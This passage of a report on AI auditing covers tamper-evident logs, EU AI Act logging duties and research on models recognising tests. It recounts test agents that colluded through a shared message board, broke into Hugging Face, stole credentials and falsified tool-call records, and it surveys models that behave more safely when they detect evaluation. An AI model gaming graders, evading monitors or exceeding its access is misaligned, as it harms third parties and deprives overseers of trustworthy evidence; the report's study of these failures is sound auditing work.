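*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that keeps a chained log of this kind. It sorts events into six types: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision and a person's sign-off. Each event links to the earlier ones it depended on. An auditor can start from the refusal and follow the links back to the recommendation, the lending rule behind it and the document that contained the rule. If the log were ordered only by time, the auditor would have to pick these out from everything else the bank processed that morning.

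Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds on one processor core, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds for adding it to a plain list. But a model usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to answer, so the extra delay is well under 1% of that time. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Nakrani also ran 2,000 random trials of tampering, 500 each for editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events, and the check detected the tampering every time. As Nakrani says, this follows from the design, so the trials mainly confirm that the program works. The trials did not include an attacker who recomputes the whole chain, which the library cannot detect by itself. The library also relies on the software having recorded events accurately.

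### Approvals in the same log

A technical log can show that the bank changed the assistant's instructions on March 1 without showing who agreed to it. Ojewale and colleagues therefore put human decisions in the same chain as technical events. An approval authorises, for example, the use of a model version. A waiver lets a team depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement, for example that the tests were complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reason, the versions it covers and any conditions.

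Every entry includes an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, free-form details and the hashes. An auditor can use these fields to match decisions to events. If the log contains an approval for a trial at three branches, followed by a launch at every branch, the bank has exceeded its own approval. A regulator or industry body could also require every launch to have an earlier approval that covers it, and a program could check this.

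The design partly addresses the problem that two companies hold the evidence. The developer can publish a signed reference to an entry in its log, with a few harmless details such as the model's version and hash. The bank's auditor can then confirm that the entry exists and matches the bank's records without seeing the rest of the developer's log.

Ojewale and colleagues built a working demonstration that connects to common training and serving software. They report no measurements of its overhead and no trials with auditors, and list field experiments and user studies as future work. They also warn that a sequence of events does not establish a cause. If refusals rose the day after the bank changed its instructions, the log would show that order, but the auditor would still have to test whether the new instructions caused the increase.

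### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and some had impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to fool the scoring program and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store.

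METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Relevant records existed well before anyone put them together, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident show.

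| Date | Record | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving messages, and let the run continue |
| July 5 | An alert after the software store stopped working | Staff found that agents had gained administrator rights, took the store offline and closed some gaps; tests resumed on July 7 |
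| July 16 | Hugging Face's own logs of the attack, which ran from July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but saw no link to Hugging Face at first |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating one incident |

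On July 21, five days after the breach was disclosed, OpenAI publicly said its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own hardware for this, so the logs and the stolen credentials in them never left the company. The logs covered the attack on Hugging Face's systems, but identifying the attacker required matching them with OpenAI's files.

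At OpenAI, the alerts worked and staff investigated them, so more logging would not have prevented the delay. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not then know about the message board or understand its significance, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It has since extended automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions. It claims the new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

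### Rebuilding the agents' side

The METR team worked mainly from two records: a copy of the message board, which OpenAI saved on July 20, and about 1,300 agent transcripts. The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, and the team reassembled them into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning, and was often millions of tokens long. The team could follow an idea from one agent to the next by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

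Both records had gaps.

- The transcripts lacked times for individual actions. The team estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- When an agent's computing environment reset, some recent activity disappeared from its transcript. Other transcripts ended early.
- Agents also communicated through other channels, which the copy of the board did not cover.
- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" had the recorded output "SPOOFTEST".

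The falsified calls METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one METR received, but neither report settles the question. METR's evidence does show that agents could alter a tool's output before it reached the transcript, so it is safer to record tool calls from outside the environment the agent controls.

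The team tested for missing transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. At that stage it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack. The team could trace only three of them, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

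OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. METR estimates that the final collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A hash chain over the original 285 transcripts would have verified even though most of the activity was missing from them.

The reconstruction took six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and METR published it on August 26. The team of three could not read that much text in the time, so copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. The copies made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

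The team's remit was narrow too, and did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that an investigation with that scope could take weeks or months.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and check how it runs in use. Article 12 lists specific contents only for the logs of systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to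 a match and who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, to store logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different rule. Banks keep theirs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

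If no financial rule required longer storage, a bank that kept logs for only the six-month minimum could refuse an applicant in March and delete the entry just before the applicant complained in September. Because the bank built the assistant, it would probably count as both provider and deployer. The bank does not control the logs on the developer's servers, so it would need a contract that gives it access to them.

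These duties were due to apply to systems such as the loan assistant from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act, so the standards will largely determine what a log has to contain. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was still a draft in late 2025. Without a final standard, two banks could keep very different logs and both claim to comply.

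### Privacy and erasure

A log that can settle the March complaint contains the applicant's income, debts and perhaps family circumstances, and the bank would hold one for every applicant. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, in many cases, delete it on request. Companies can refuse to delete data that they must keep by law or need for a legal claim, so an applicant probably could not force the bank to delete a log during the AI Act's minimum retention period. Once neither exception applies, the bank has to delete the data, but removing an entry breaks the hash chain.

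The usual solution is to keep personal data outside the chain. The bank stores the application separately and puts only its hash in the log. AuditWeave and the design by Ojewale and colleagues both allow this. After the bank deletes the application, the chain still verifies. An auditor can confirm that the bank processed an application at 10:42 on March 12, but can no longer find out what it contained.

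A hash does not protect data that somebody can guess. A century has only about 36,500 days, so a computer can hash every possible date of birth almost instantly and see which one matches. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the record.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging details about an exchange rather than its full text where possible, and recording who reads the logs. Both measures protect applicants, but some faults are harder to trace when investigators can see less text, as Anthropic's engineers found with the 2025 bugs in Claude.

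Ojewale and colleagues also warn against using logs to surveil staff. The auditor, however, wants to know how long a loan officer spent on each file. The bank could reduce this conflict by recording such details for only a random sample of decisions.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The agents' chains of thought were among the most useful records of the Hugging Face attack. Their actions alone looked like an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR concluded from their reasoning and messages that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI also reviewed reasoning from earlier training and test runs and found that its models wrote very openly about trying to deceive automated graders.

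This openness may not last. METR found that many agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests the agents' apparent lack of interest may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If a developer rewarded models for harmless-looking reasoning, the models might learn to leave out the incriminating parts while behaving as before.

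Reasoning can also become less useful to auditors from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, is harder to monitor. An auditor may therefore learn less from a newer model's log than from an equally complete log of an older one.

The bank may also receive only a summary of the model's reasoning, because some services hide the original. METR's team could read the raw text at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI let the team publish only 30 excerpts, to protect intellectual property.

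An auditor can check some of what a model writes against other records. If the loan assistant's reasoning includes "I checked the credit report" and neither the tool log nor the credit bureau's records show a request, the statement is almost certainly false. The model's stated reason for a recommendation is harder to check. If the assistant wrote that it recommended refusal because the applicant's income was unstable, no log can confirm that this was the reason. The auditor would have to rerun the March application with a steadier income and see whether the recommendation changed.

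## Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The bank's auditor submitted 500 invented applications and found that the loan assistant treated matched pairs equally. If the assistant can tell invented applications from real ones, that result may not hold for customers. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, and the term covers four different things.

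1. The model can tell a test from ordinary use when somebody asks it to.
2. Its activations differ between tests and ordinary use, whether or not it can put the difference into words.
3. It says without prompting that it may be in a test, usually in its chain of thought.
4. It behaves differently because it takes itself to be in a test.

A model can do one of these without the others. The loan assistant might correctly label an invented application when asked, yet never consider whether an application is real while assessing it. It might also write "this looks like a test" and then make the same recommendation it would have made anyway. Recognition and behaviour therefore need to be measured separately, and even different measures of recognition often disagree.

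### Asking the model

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split equally among chat tests, ordinary chats, tests of agents and ordinary agent work. Nine models read each transcript and answered five differently worded questions about whether it came from a test. Two people did the same exercise.

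The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* gives the scores as AUCs. The AUC here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| | Chat | Agent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best models | 0.71 to 0.77 | 0.95 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| People | 0.81 | 0.996 |

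Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o close behind. The human baseline is rough because it comes from two people, and developers have since released much stronger models. The models could also often identify a test's purpose. Given several options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right purpose 93% of the time when told that the transcript was a test, and 84% when not told. When asked an open question without that hint, it was right nearly half the time.

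All the models used the label "test" too often. AUC does not reveal this because it depends only on the ranking. A model that gave every ordinary chat a 90% chance of being a test and every real test a 95% chance would have a perfect AUC of 1. The error matters more in deployment, where tests are rare, than in a sample that was half tests. Suppose the loan assistant labelled 90% of tests correctly but also mislabelled 20% of genuine applications as tests. Among the auditor's 500 applications and 50,000 genuine ones, it would flag 450 tests and 10,000 genuine applications, so about one flag in 23 would be correct.

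The main weakness of this method is that the question can suggest its own answer. Some models reasoned that anyone who asks whether a transcript is a test is probably running one. A correct answer about a finished transcript also shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't establish whether it noticed while doing the task.

### Reading the activations

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, is a way to check whether the model recognises a test without asking it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues built one for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025).

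1. They prepared pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair might ask the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with "yes" as the answer in one and "no" in the other.
2. They ran the texts through the model and recorded the activations at the answer, in each of the model's 80 layers.
3. In each layer they subtracted the average for ordinary use, u, from the average for tests, t, and scaled the result to a length of 1:

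v = (t − u) / |t − u|

4. To score a new prompt, they multiplied each token's activations by v, number by number, added up the products and averaged over the tokens. A prompt on the test side of a threshold counts as a test.

With only two activations per token, the averages might be (3, 1) for tests and (1, 1) for ordinary use. The difference is (2, 0), so v is (1, 0). A prompt with average activations of (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, so with a threshold of 2 it counts as a test. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for tests and ordinary use.

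The team tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and got an AUC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, a classifier based on prompt length 0.584, and one that counted special characters 0.598. The team picked the best layer using the same prompts, so 0.816 is probably slightly too high.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on four existing tests of deception. It classed 100% of the prompts in one as test-like, and 94%, 81% and 37% in the others. The 37% was for short prompts that describe fairly realistic situations. In some of these datasets, the probe rated scripted conversations in which the model deceives somebody as more test-like than honest versions, so it may be reacting partly to the deception.

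Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to models of 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They claimed that the signal grows with size along a power law. If N is the number of parameters, and c and k are constants, that would mean

|AUC − 0.5| = c × N^k

Each tenfold increase in model size would then multiply the probe's margin over random guessing by the same factor, so researchers could forecast the signal's strength in larger models.

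The evidence for this is thin. The paper's text gives no exponent and no measure of fit. The headline count is 15 models from four families, but the appendix names only ten in those families, so the count seems to include the Qwen models that the team left out of the trend. The team excluded the Qwen models because it suspected that test data had leaked into their training, but those models also failed to show the expected increase. The largest Gemma model was an outlier too. The measure is a distance from 0.5, so a probe that ranks tests below ordinary prompts counts as a success.

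In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the exercise on 11 models, with more sizes in some families. Manek also asked each model directly whether the same 400 prompts came from tests.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUC | Accuracy when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
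| | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The signal rises and falls with model size in Qwen and shrinks steadily in Gemma. The two studies used different versions of Gemma and Llama, so Manek's figures do not disprove the earlier ones. But a law that requires excluding Qwen and fails for Gemma 2 is a poor basis for forecasting, and neither study included a model near the current frontier.

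The smallest Llama has the highest AUC in the table, yet it did no better than chance when asked whether it was being tested, and gave a readable answer only 60% of the time. Its probe probably picks up something simpler about how test prompts are written, since this model seems unlikely to have a clearer notion of being tested than one 32 times its size.

### What models say unprompted

Developers' system cards often report how frequently a model says, without being prompted, that it might be in a test. A second language model reads the chain of thought and flags such statements.

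The rates in the next table for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessors come from *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, and the rate for GPT-5 comes from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are the UK AI Security Institute's measurements, which Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's system card.

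| Model | Unprompted mentions of a test | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude models before Sonnet 4.5 | 1–3% | Behavioural audits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10–15% | Behavioural audits |
| GPT-5 | 14% of samples | Apollo's tests; counts only mentions of an alignment test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | UK institute's tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | UK institute's tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1% of turns | Behavioural audits |

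Rates from different testers are not comparable, because the tests, judges and units of counting differ. Later system cards also show no consistent trend. Anthropic describes the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 as "significantly higher than in prior models". *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did, but that another of Anthropic's measurements suggested the opposite.

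OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", or reasoning in the chain of thought about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI's category is broad and includes awareness of alignment tests. A model that reasons about how a program will mark its code is metagaming even if it doesn't treat the task as a safety test, so rates of metagaming should not be compared with Anthropic's figures.

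Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, give two reasons to treat these rates as a lower bound. A model can recognise a test without writing so, and outsiders often see only a summary of the reasoning. When the UK institute asked the two Opus models after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted about a fifth as often. Someone who saw only the unprompted rate would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

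For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signs of awareness in the activations. By this measure the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The digest also breaks the result down by turn:

| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
| --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
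| In both | 0.3% |

Reading the model's activations found about six times as many test-aware turns as reading its text did. But it found nothing in most of the turns where the model openly mentioned a test (0.8 of 1.1 percentage points), so neither method can be used to check how much the other misses.

A judge can also flag passages that don't show test recognition. One reader of Bharadwaj and Kirk's *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026) noticed that the flagged passages included "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries". A model could write this because it suspects a user of trying to get round its rules, without recognising an evaluation. The published rates are a lower bound only if the flagged passages do show that the model recognised a test.

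*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the activations of six open models, with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters, to their statements about being tested. Probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. The judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Prompts with higher probe scores were hardly more likely to produce a statement about being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in every layer, and for four of the six models a random direction correlated at least as strongly as the probe. All the prompts in this comparison came from one test of honesty and very few outputs mentioned a test, so a modest link would have been hard to detect.

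### A model that marks the tests it recognises

To find out how much a method misses, researchers need a model whose recognition of a test they can observe independently. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (notes on the kind of value a variable holds) to its Python code when it thought it was being evaluated. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams) used models of this kind and regenerated their reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests than outside them, and a smaller model used them 65 points more often.

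Type hints work only for programming tasks. Donnelly and colleagues' model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, signals recognition on any subject.

1. They had GPT-4.1 write 164,470 documents about an invented company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe that someone is evaluating them. They trained Qwen on these documents.
2. The trained model used the symbol, but first reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The team collected its answers to benchmark questions that carried the symbol, and its answers to real users' messages that did not.
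3. Another model edited the talk of tests and symbols out of the reasoning. The team then trained the model to prefer the edited versions.

The finished model put § in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of its answers to messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. It seldom mentioned tests in its reasoning, although on three of the exam-style benchmarks it still openly recognised a test question in 11% to 20% of answers.

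The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, although the original Qwen model's output expressed suspicion about the purpose of those requests 14% of the time. The symbol tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question rather than doubts about why someone is asking. The training examples may have encouraged this, since all those with the symbol came from benchmarks.

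Donnelly and colleagues then tested three ways of predicting the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built all three on the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on the symbol's meaning.

- Probes, as described above. The best of ten came from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test or its purpose.
- The Jacobian Lens, which estimates what words a set of activations will tend to produce later. The team measured how strongly it pointed to words about evaluation.
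- Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The team asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method, measured just before the model started to reason. BBH is a set of reasoning puzzles, and EvalAwareBench and Triggers are collections made to study evaluation awareness.

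| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

No method did better than chance on Triggers, one of the four sets. The figures also overstate how well the methods work, because the team chose the best version of each method after seeing the scores. An auditor could not have known in advance which of the ten probes to use.

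This was meant to be an easy case, with obvious cues and a model that reveals its recognition in every marked answer. Recognition would presumably be harder to detect in a frontier model that hides it. But the study covers one model and one way of training it, and a method that fails to predict a trained habit may still detect recognition that arises naturally.

### Where recognition comes from

The rate can rise sharply during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports results from joint work between Apollo Research and OpenAI on an experimental OpenAI model. Between an early and a late checkpoint of one reinforcement-learning run, the share of cases in which the chain of thought showed evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one example, the model wrote that the scoring might reward it for declining. Comparing two checkpoints does not establish what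 caused the increase, and the rate would also rise if the model learned to write out more of its thinking.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from every stage of training for its OLMo 3 models, so they can be studied more closely. The only difference between OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and OLMo-3-32B-Think is that the former had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, yet it mentions tests nearly twice as often. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave checkpoints the same 444 safety prompts, eight times each, and had a judge check the reasoning for mentions of tests. They also looked for such mentions in the answers the model had learned from, using 6,735 prompts that two of the stages share.

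| Stage | What the model learns from | Mentions in those answers | Mentions by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Large amounts of text | Not measured | About 1.2% of chains of thought at the end |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers by DeepSeek-R1, to imitate | 21% | Rise sharply |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one better and one worse | 8% in the better, 1.6% in the worse | Fall sharply |
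| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Not released | Rise by about half on average |

The rise during fine-tuning occurred because DeepSeek-R1's outputs often included speculation about whether it was in a test, and OLMo learned to produce similar text. A model can therefore pick up this habit from another model's text, regardless of what it has learned about tests.

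The fall in preference training is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model saw many good answers that did not mention tests. A reader objected that this kind of training depends on the difference between the better and worse answers in each pair, and the better ones mentioned tests more often, so the rate should have risen. The fall may also depend on the prompts. On a test of honesty, Heidari and colleagues found signs of awareness in 0.9% of outputs from the 32-billion-parameter base model, 3.4% after fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% after the final stage. In both studies, the rate rises in fine-tuning and again in the final stage.

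Nobody has shown why reinforcement learning has this effect, and the institute did not release the answers that OLMo wrote during that stage. One plausible reason is that every task in this kind of training has a grader. A model that works out what the grader scores highly tends to earn more reward, and may keep doing this in other settings.

Models may also recognise tests because their training data included test material. In Needham and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models identified some benchmarks by name, including MMLU and the programming test SWE-bench. Manek checked whether the 11 open models had memorised the 400 prompts used for the probes. Given the first 60% of a prompt, none of them could reproduce the rest, and all predicted the prompts slightly less well than similar ones from the same collection. This is evidence against memorisation, but a model can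 also learn what tests look like from papers and web pages about AI evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues used invented documents to show that training on text alone can teach a model a rule about how to behave in tests.

Finally, many tests look artificial. The models in Needham and colleagues' study cited unusual formatting, synthetic web pages and the hidden "flags" that players must find in security exercises as signs of a test. OLMo mentioned tests least often on Fortress, the set whose prompts give the most realistic context. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario around it. An auditor who adds letterheads and branch addresses to the invented loan applications may gain little if no real customer would ask for such a loan.

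### Recognising a test or recognising its style

If tests look different from ordinary use, a probe can tell the two apart without detecting whether the model believes it is being tested. Nguyen and colleagues found that their probe reacted to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make". That first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than the best version of any of the three methods. Comparisons with prompt length and special characters rule out only the simplest alternative explanations.

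A better control would vary the style and the purpose of a prompt separately.

| | Looks like a benchmark | Looks like ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use | A student pastes in an exam question and asks for help | A customer applies for a loan |
| Test | A researcher submits the exam question to score the model | The auditor resubmits an old application |

A probe for style would react to everything in the left-hand column, whereas a probe for tests would react to everything in the bottom row. If the auditor's copy of an old application is identical to the original, the model has nothing to recognise, so the copy needs a clue that changes the prompt's purpose but not its style. This could be a line in the bank's instructions that names an auditor as the reader of the recommendation. The original would have a line of the same length that names a loan officer instead. Researchers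 would build the probe on prompts in one style and try it on prompts in the other, to see whether its score depends on the line or the style.

Donnelly and colleagues did something similar with the symbol. Telling the model in its instructions that the conversation was not an evaluation cut the symbol from 99.7% to 0.1% of answers on MMLU, although the questions still looked like exam questions. Telling it that the conversation was an evaluation raised the symbol from 5% to 94.3% of answers on HarmBench. So the symbol depends on more than format. However, telling the model that it was in deployment left the symbol at 98.3% on MMLU. The team points out that a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at the same time.

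Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output, a method called steering. Heidari and colleagues pushed four models' activations towards the test side of their probe, and the judge's score for mentions of a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 3. The direction therefore influences what the models write. But they had built the direction from sentences such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator", so the push may simply have made the models write about evaluation. Researchers could rule this out by showing that a direction built from texts about evaluations of other systems has less effect on what the model says about its own situation.

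## Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. The software monitored signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and ran the car's full emissions controls when these matched a laboratory test. On the road, the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

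An AI model could pass an audit in the same way if its conduct depended on signs of a test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, express this as a mixture. Let w be a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how strongly the input x looks to the model like a test. The probability of an action a is then

P(a | x) = (1 − w) × P_ordinary(a | x) + w × P_test(a | x)

Volkswagen engineers programmed their cars to run differently in the laboratory than on the road. Investigators could look for that rule in the software and ask who had ordered it. Nobody writes such a rule for a language model. Training may have produced one, perhaps one that changes behaviour by degrees and only on some subjects, or it may have produced none. If the model acts the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognition does not distort the result.

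### How far a score could be off

Suppose a model recognises 30% of test runs, and commits harmful acts in 1% of those and 4% of the rest. The test reports

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 4% = 3.1%

If nothing in real use looks like a test to the model, the rate in real use would be 4%, and the test would understate it by 0.9 percentage points, or nearly a quarter.

The error grows if the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so. For example, it might mention a test in 30% of runs and silently recognise one in another 30%, with a 1% rate of harm in both groups. For the runs without a mention to average 4%, the remaining 40% of runs must have a rate of 6.25%. The overall rate in the test would still be 3.1%, about half the rate in real use.

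Both calculations assume that recognition caused the difference. The next table shows 1,000 test runs in which recognition had no effect. Half the requests are blatantly harmful, and the model always refuses those. The other half are subtle, and it complies with 6% of them. It also recognises blatant requests as tests more often than subtle ones.

| Harmful acts | Test recognised | Test not recognised |
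| --- | --- | --- |
| Blatant requests | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| Subtle requests | 3 of 50 | 27 of 450 |
| Total | 3 of 300 (1%) | 27 of 700 (3.9%) |

The totals are almost the same as in the first example, but within each row recognition makes no difference. An auditor who "corrected" the overall rate of 3% to 3.9% would introduce an error. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change recognition while keeping the task the same.

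### Editing what the model writes

Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, edited the chains of thought of OpenAI models and measured covert actions, in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. According to Hobbhahn, who worked on the study, covert actions became more common when the team removed reasoning about being evaluated and less common when it inserted such reasoning from another transcript. The changes were statistically clear, but neither edit changed the outcome every time. Hobbhahn suggests that a model may still partly recognise the test after the visible text is deleted.

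The project also found that some of its alignment training at least doubled how often the model mentioned evaluation. Some of the apparent benefit of that training could therefore come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

Fan and colleagues began each of 17 models' chains of thought with a fixed statement that this was an evaluation. The share of safe answers rose by 33 percentage points on average. It rose from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, but hardly changed for three others. One of the study's two benchmarks places each harmful request within instructions to play an unscrupulous character. The statement might work there simply by interrupting the role, so a fairer comparison would include an equally jarring sentence on another subject.

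The team also tested whether past interactions help models recognise a test. All the models in this comparison had instructions to consider their situation. Giving them a memory of their five most recent test exchanges raised the rate at which they recognised the test from 22% to 55%, and the share of safe answers from 36% to 64%. An auditor who submits 500 invented loan applications in one long session could create the same problem.

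*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) examines refusals by Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. According to Bharadwaj's summary, the paper found that newer models mention evaluation more often, which inflates their safety scores. If so, comparing an old model with its successor will exaggerate the improvement in safety.

Editing text cannot expose a model that recognises a test without saying so. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) trained models on descriptions of tests. The models then scored safer without mentioning a test, so an auditor reading their reasoning would have had no warning. But such descriptions also explain what testers regard as harmful, and a model could learn from them to avoid those things everywhere. The higher score is misleading only if the model behaves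 worse in ordinary use.

### Changing the activations

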